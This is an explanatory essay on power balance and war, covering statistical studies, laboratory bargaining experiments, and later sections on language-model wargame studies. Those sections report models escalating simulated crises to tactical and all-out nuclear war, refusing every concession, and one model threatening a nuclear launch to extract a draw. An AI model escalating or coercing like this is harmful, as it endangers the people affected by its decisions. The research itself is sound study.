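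Stuart Bremer used far more data in *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), comparing pairs of states in every year from 1816 to 1965. War was less likely to begin when one state was overwhelmingly stronger than the other, although sharing a border made a bigger difference. This also seems to support Organski. But a very weak state may avoid war by giving way before anyone mobilises, and a count of wars doesn't include such concessions.

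Studies of this kind usually measure strength with a capability ratio. Researchers combine each state's military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy use, total population and urban population into a single score. State A's capability ratio against state B is A's score divided by the sum of both scores. If A scores 0.06 and B scores 0.02, the ratio is 0.75, but A's chance of winning, p, may be different.

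Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the capability ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to full wars. They then used machine learning on the same data to build a measure that predicted outcomes about ten times better. The improvement may still be modest in absolute terms. For example, if the capability ratio reduced prediction errors by 1%, a measure ten times better would reduce them by 10%.

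The online textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* describes other measures of strength. Early studies used gross domestic product, and a 2020 proposal subtracts from it the minimum a country needs to keep its population alive. A government could spend the remainder on an army, so the remainder seems a better guide to strength than population size. But it doesn't measure how well the army fights or how much the country's leaders care about the dispute.

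A study that measures p badly can't show much about how p affects the risk of war. The problem is worse in tests of Powell's prediction that the risk depends on the gap between power and benefits, because these tests also require a measure of benefits. William Reed and colleagues published such a test in 2008. When Carroll and Kenkel repeated it with their new measure of power, they found instead that conflict was most likely when the state with fewer benefits was much stronger than its rival.

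This fits the rule that A fights when p − q exceeds c_A. But the result may not be reliable, since it reversed when two researchers changed one measure. Benefits are at least as hard to measure as power, because states dispute several things at once and value them differently.

### Weaker states that start wars

In *Asymmetric Conflicts* (1994), T. V. Paul collected six cases of weaker states attacking stronger ones: Japan's attacks on Russia in 1904 and the United States in 1941, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, Pakistan's attack on India in 1965, Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 and Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982.

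Several of these states didn't need to defeat their opponent's whole army to get what they wanted. Egypt sought a foothold across the Suez Canal that would restart negotiations over the Sinai, and Argentina hoped that Britain would not fight for distant islands. Their chance of reaching a limited goal was much better than their chance of winning an all-out war, which is closer to what a capability ratio based on steel production and population measures.

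Paul's cases show that weaker states do start wars, but not how often. Estimating that would also require counting the weak states that were in a similar position and stayed at peace.

Weaker sides also win more often than their resources would suggest. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined wars between very unequal opponents from 1800 to 1998. The weaker side won about 29% of them overall, and 55% of those after 1950. He attributes many of these victories to strategy, such as using guerrilla warfare against an army prepared for open battle.

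A typical weak state's chance of winning may have been lower than 29%, because the weak states that fight may be stronger than they look. Suppose that 100 states each appear to have a 20% chance of winning against a stronger rival. Eighty are as weak as they look, so they give way. The other 20 have better commanders or a more determined population, which raises their chance to 50%, so they fight and win about ten of their 20 wars. A researcher who looks only at wars will find that weak states win about 50% of the time, although the average chance for all 100 states was 26%.

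This selection effect probably also explains part of the capability ratio's poor record. Carroll and Kenkel could observe outcomes only for disputes that took place, and a state that looked weak by this measure had less reason to enter a dispute if it had no hidden advantage. The ratio might therefore predict outcomes better if disputes arose at random.

### Assigning strength at random

In a laboratory, experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding who is strong. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, had pairs of players bargain over 549 points. If they didn't agree, they fought a contest in which each player's chance of winning equaled their share of total effort (the ratio form, with m = 1).

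Each unit of effort cost the stronger player 4 points and the weaker player 5 when power was nearly balanced, and 2 and 7 points when it was unbalanced. Both players knew these costs before they bargained. The four main versions of the experiment had 288 participants, who each played 30 rounds, with a new random partner and role every round.

In some sessions the computer proposed giving each player a share equal to their equilibrium chance of winning, which is the division x = p. The players fought if both rejected the proposal, and had a 90% chance of fighting if only one did. In other sessions each player demanded a share without seeing the other's demand, and they fought if the two demands added up to more than 549.

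The table gives the predicted payoffs as fractions of the prize, followed by how often the players fought.

| | Nearly balanced | Unbalanced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger player's chance of winning | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Each player's cost of fighting | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Stronger player's payoff from fighting | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Weaker player's payoff from fighting | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Conflict with a fixed proposal | 33.6% | 35.9% |
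| Conflict with the players' own demands | 26.9% | 53.2% |

With a fixed proposal, the balance of power made no significant difference to how often the players fought, as Wittman had predicted. When the players chose their own demands, conflict was about twice as common when power was unbalanced.

This is partly because an equal split is an obvious compromise only when both sides would accept it. When power was nearly balanced, 46% of pairs divided the prize equally. When it was unbalanced, fewer than 1% did, because the stronger player could expect 60% of the prize from fighting. Any division that gave the stronger player between 60% and 95% would have been better for both players than a fight, but they had to agree on one without talking.

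Herbst and colleagues tested this explanation by showing players a suggested division before they made their demands. This hardly helped, and the rate of conflict under unbalanced power was still 51.2%. Difficulty coordinating therefore seems to be only part of the problem. Players' demands also varied more under unbalanced power, perhaps because they disagreed more about what the stronger side deserved or how likely it was to win.

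When the unbalanced pairs reached an agreement, the stronger player received 312 points on average and the weaker one 178. When they fought, the stronger player averaged 319 and the weaker one 3, so stronger players gained nothing by agreeing. Strength protected players from very bad deals, but almost all the points saved by avoiding a fight went to the weaker side.

### Changing the offer without changing the strength

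Three other versions of the fixed-proposal game changed the proposed division but not the players' fighting costs. These versions come closest to directly testing the difference between capability and payoff.

| Player | Expected points from fighting | Points offered | Share of offers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly stronger | 169 | 427 | 3.2% |
| Slightly stronger | 169 | 305 | 9.1% |
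| Slightly stronger | 169 | 274 or 275 | 35.1% |
| Slightly weaker | 108 | 274 or 275 | 8.3% |
| Slightly weaker | 108 | 244 | 29.7% |
| Slightly weaker | 108 | 122 | 61.8% |
| Much stronger | 332 | 427 | 8.6% |
| Much stronger | 332 | 305 | 45.4% |
| Much weaker | 27 | 244 | 8.1% |
| Much weaker | 27 | 122 | 32.9% |

Players of any given strength rejected lower offers more often. Much stronger players rejected an offer of 305 points about five times as often as an offer of 427. Strength also mattered when the offer was the same. Players offered 122 points rejected them 61.8% of the time if they were slightly weaker than their opponent and 32.9% of the time if they were much weaker. Both patterns should appear if people compare the offer with the payoff from fighting.

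But players consider more than the average number of points. In nine of the ten rows, the offer was worth more than the fight, so a player who wanted as many points as possible should have accepted. The exception is the much stronger player offered 305 points, whose average payoff from fighting was 332, and even these players accepted more than half the time.

The original proposals gave each player a share equal to their chance of winning, and under them the weaker player was more likely to start the fight. In theory, a much weaker player who turned down 122 points would get about 27 on average by fighting, and in practice they got far less. Herbst and colleagues suggest that some people care about finishing ahead of their opponent. Accepting 122 points while the other player takes 427 guarantees finishing behind, whereas fighting gives the weaker player a chance to finish ahead. Biologists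 call a similar pattern in animals the desperado effect. An animal that always gives way to stronger rivals will always lose, so it may do better by taking a risk.

Ordinary spite explains these rejections less well. Each side could expect to end up with 95 fewer points by fighting than by accepting the proposal, so a weaker player who valued each point the opponent lost at half a point of their own would still be worse off fighting. Some of the rejections may have been mistakes, since much weaker players turned down only about 20% of offers in the later rounds.

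Other experiments also find that the expected payoff doesn't fully explain the choice to fight. In *Do groups fight more?*, Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023) kept the expected monetary gain from fighting constant and varied whether players fought alone or in pairs. People were more likely to choose conflict when they would fight as part of a group.

A much stronger player should turn down a coin toss for the prize if the expected payoff of fighting is more than half the prize's value. Yet when Sheremeta and two co-authors let players settle by a random device instead, there was less conflict between very unequal players as well as between players of similar strength. People seem willing to give up some of the advantage of strength for a simple and fair procedure.

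When players can choose how strong to become, equality may help keep the peace for another reason. Abbink (2019) studied a game in which players bought weapons, and only the player with more of them could strike. A strike destroyed almost all the victim's ability to earn money and to strike back. A balance of power kept the peace effectively, which is unsurprising because neither player could attack without a lead in weapons. Deterrence also worked better when players couldn't see how many weapons the other had bought. The experiments on shifting power suggested that expectations about the future matter too, and Villeval and co-authors found the most conflict when players faced declining economic prospects.

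### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models. In two 2024 studies, one by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues and the other by Max Lamparth and colleagues, earlier models tended to escalate simulated conflicts. In Lamparth's study, which simulated a crisis between the United States and China, the models were more aggressive than national security experts.

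In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached strategic nuclear threats. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a random accident built into the game turned it into all-out war.

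GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. The results below are for its games against other models, except for its use of nuclear weapons, which covers all its games.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| Median of its highest escalation level (1,000 is all-out nuclear war) | 175 | 900 |

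GPT-5.2 had the same military capabilities with and without a deadline. Payne concludes that a country's material power does not determine how a crisis develops. This is consistent with the comparison of payoffs, because a deadline turns a side's current losses into a final defeat. Once waiting would no longer help, GPT-5.2 had less to lose from a gamble, like the side facing ruin in the earlier example. Claude, however, escalated to about the same level in both conditions.

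Payne acknowledges that the deadline was part of the story in each scenario, so something else in the story may have caused the change. The games with deadlines included a government fighting for its survival and a country that feared a first strike. Either situation might have made a model more aggressive even without a deadline.

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 was usually restrained because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. On this view, training made the model tend to avoid escalation, but the prospect of certain defeat could override that tendency. This is plausible, but Payne could not check it without access to the details of OpenAI's training.

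The rules also encouraged escalation. Each turn, territory moved towards the side that had acted more aggressively, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. The code did not specify what the models should value, so it gave no figure for how bad a nuclear strike would be for the country that ordered it. In terms of p − c_A, the models had information on how escalation raised p but had to guess c_A. A model that treated the exercise as a game to win could reasonably have set c_A close to zero.

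The roles mattered too. The instructions described one leader as worried about looking weak and the other as having staked his reputation on challenging the established order, so it is less surprising that neither made concessions. Payne also reports that in every game about a rising and a declining power, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. But they had read in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again, so this is weak evidence that they would have thought of a preventive attack themselves.

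### Simpler games between language models

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a game with little narrative. In each period, two agents in equal positions chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. Chupilkin told the models how the payoffs ranked, which matched a prisoner's dilemma, but gave no numbers. Four models each played 20 games in each of four versions, for a total of 320 games.

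| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first period | Wars with more than one attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 51 of 52 | 52% |
| Three agents | 81% | 59 of 65 | 78% |
| Known length of ten periods | 100% | 60 of 80 | 65% |
| Public messages | 43% | 33 of 34 | 21% |

Neither side had an advantage in strength in any version, so differences in capability between the agents can't explain these results. Knowing which period was last had the effect that theory predicts. Agents have no future to protect in period ten, so each should attack then. That removes the reason for restraint in period nine, and so on back to the start. Anthropic's Sonnet never went to war in the basic version but did so in every game once it knew when the game would end.

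The effect of messages is harder to interpret. According to Chupilkin's description, agents could read each other's messages only after the first period, but nearly all the wars began in that period. Even so, first-period attacks occurred in 64% of the basic games and 41% of those with messages. The prospect of communication may have made cooperation seem possible to the models, or the mention of messages in the instructions may have made the situation seem friendlier.

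Across all four versions, GPT-5's games ended in war 96% of the time and Sonnet's 33%. But a model's record in one game seems to be a poor guide to how it will behave in another. In Payne's study, Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, and GPT-5.2 was the more restrained model when there was no deadline.

Low rates of agreement can also reflect a game's scoring rather than a preference for conflict. In *Age of LLM* (2026), models played a strategy game in which they could negotiate while preparing to attack each other. They accepted only one of 14 peace proposals, three of 46 ceasefires and three of 59 ultimatums. A win earned 3 points and an agreed peace earned each side 1. If a loss earned nothing, a model should have accepted peace only if its chance of winning was below one third. The two sides' chances can't both be below one third unless some matches end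 without a winner, so at least one side would usually do better by fighting.

The only peace proposal that was accepted went to a side that was losing. A DeepSeek model threatened a nuclear launch and offered a draw, and its opponent, GLM 5.2, accepted because it judged that it could not respond in time. Accepting was sensible for GLM 5.2, but DeepSeek's offer is harder to explain, because if its threat was genuine, it gave up a likely 3 points for a certain 1.

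### Whether models respond to the payoffs

Few of these games varied the payoff from fighting while keeping everything else fixed. The bargaining study *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) came closer by giving buyers and sellers strong or weak alternatives to a deal and different amounts of time pressure. A seller with a poor alternative should settle for less, just as a side with a low payoff from fighting should.

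The models mostly ignored their alternatives. Weak sellers still opened with extremely high prices, and the models tended to concede more when they were strong than when they were weak, the reverse of what bargaining theory predicts. Only GPT-4.1-nano held its position more firmly when it was strong. These were OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, so more capable models may do better.

Models can also respond to changes that should not matter. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play 10,000 ten-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, with each model playing against a copy of itself. The basic penalties were 0, 2, 6 and 10. In other versions, the researchers multiplied all four by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000.

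Multiplying every penalty by 1,000 is like changing the units, so it doesn't affect which action is better or how patient an agent must be to cooperate. Yet the models' rates of cooperation changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. The effect also depended on whether the instructions were in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic.

Some of the differences between languages may come from the instructions, because the Chinese and Arabic versions listed penalties but told the models to maximise a reward. This can't explain the effect of scale within a single language. Surprisingly, when no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more after being told they were selfish than after being told they were cooperative.

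This makes it risky to infer a preference for conflict or peace from any single set of games. A model that attacks when the stake is 10 might cooperate when the same game has a stake of 10,000. Payne had only 21 games, which he says were too few to establish all his findings with confidence. Han and colleagues had many more, but their larger sample only shows more clearly how much the models' answers depend on how the game is presented.

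The models lost nothing if their imaginary countries were destroyed, whereas the students in Herbst's experiment were playing for money. A better test for language models would change the offer while keeping each side's chance of winning and cost of fighting fixed, as Herbst's experiment did. Researchers could then repeat the test with different wording and units to see whether the model still switches from accepting to fighting at the same point.
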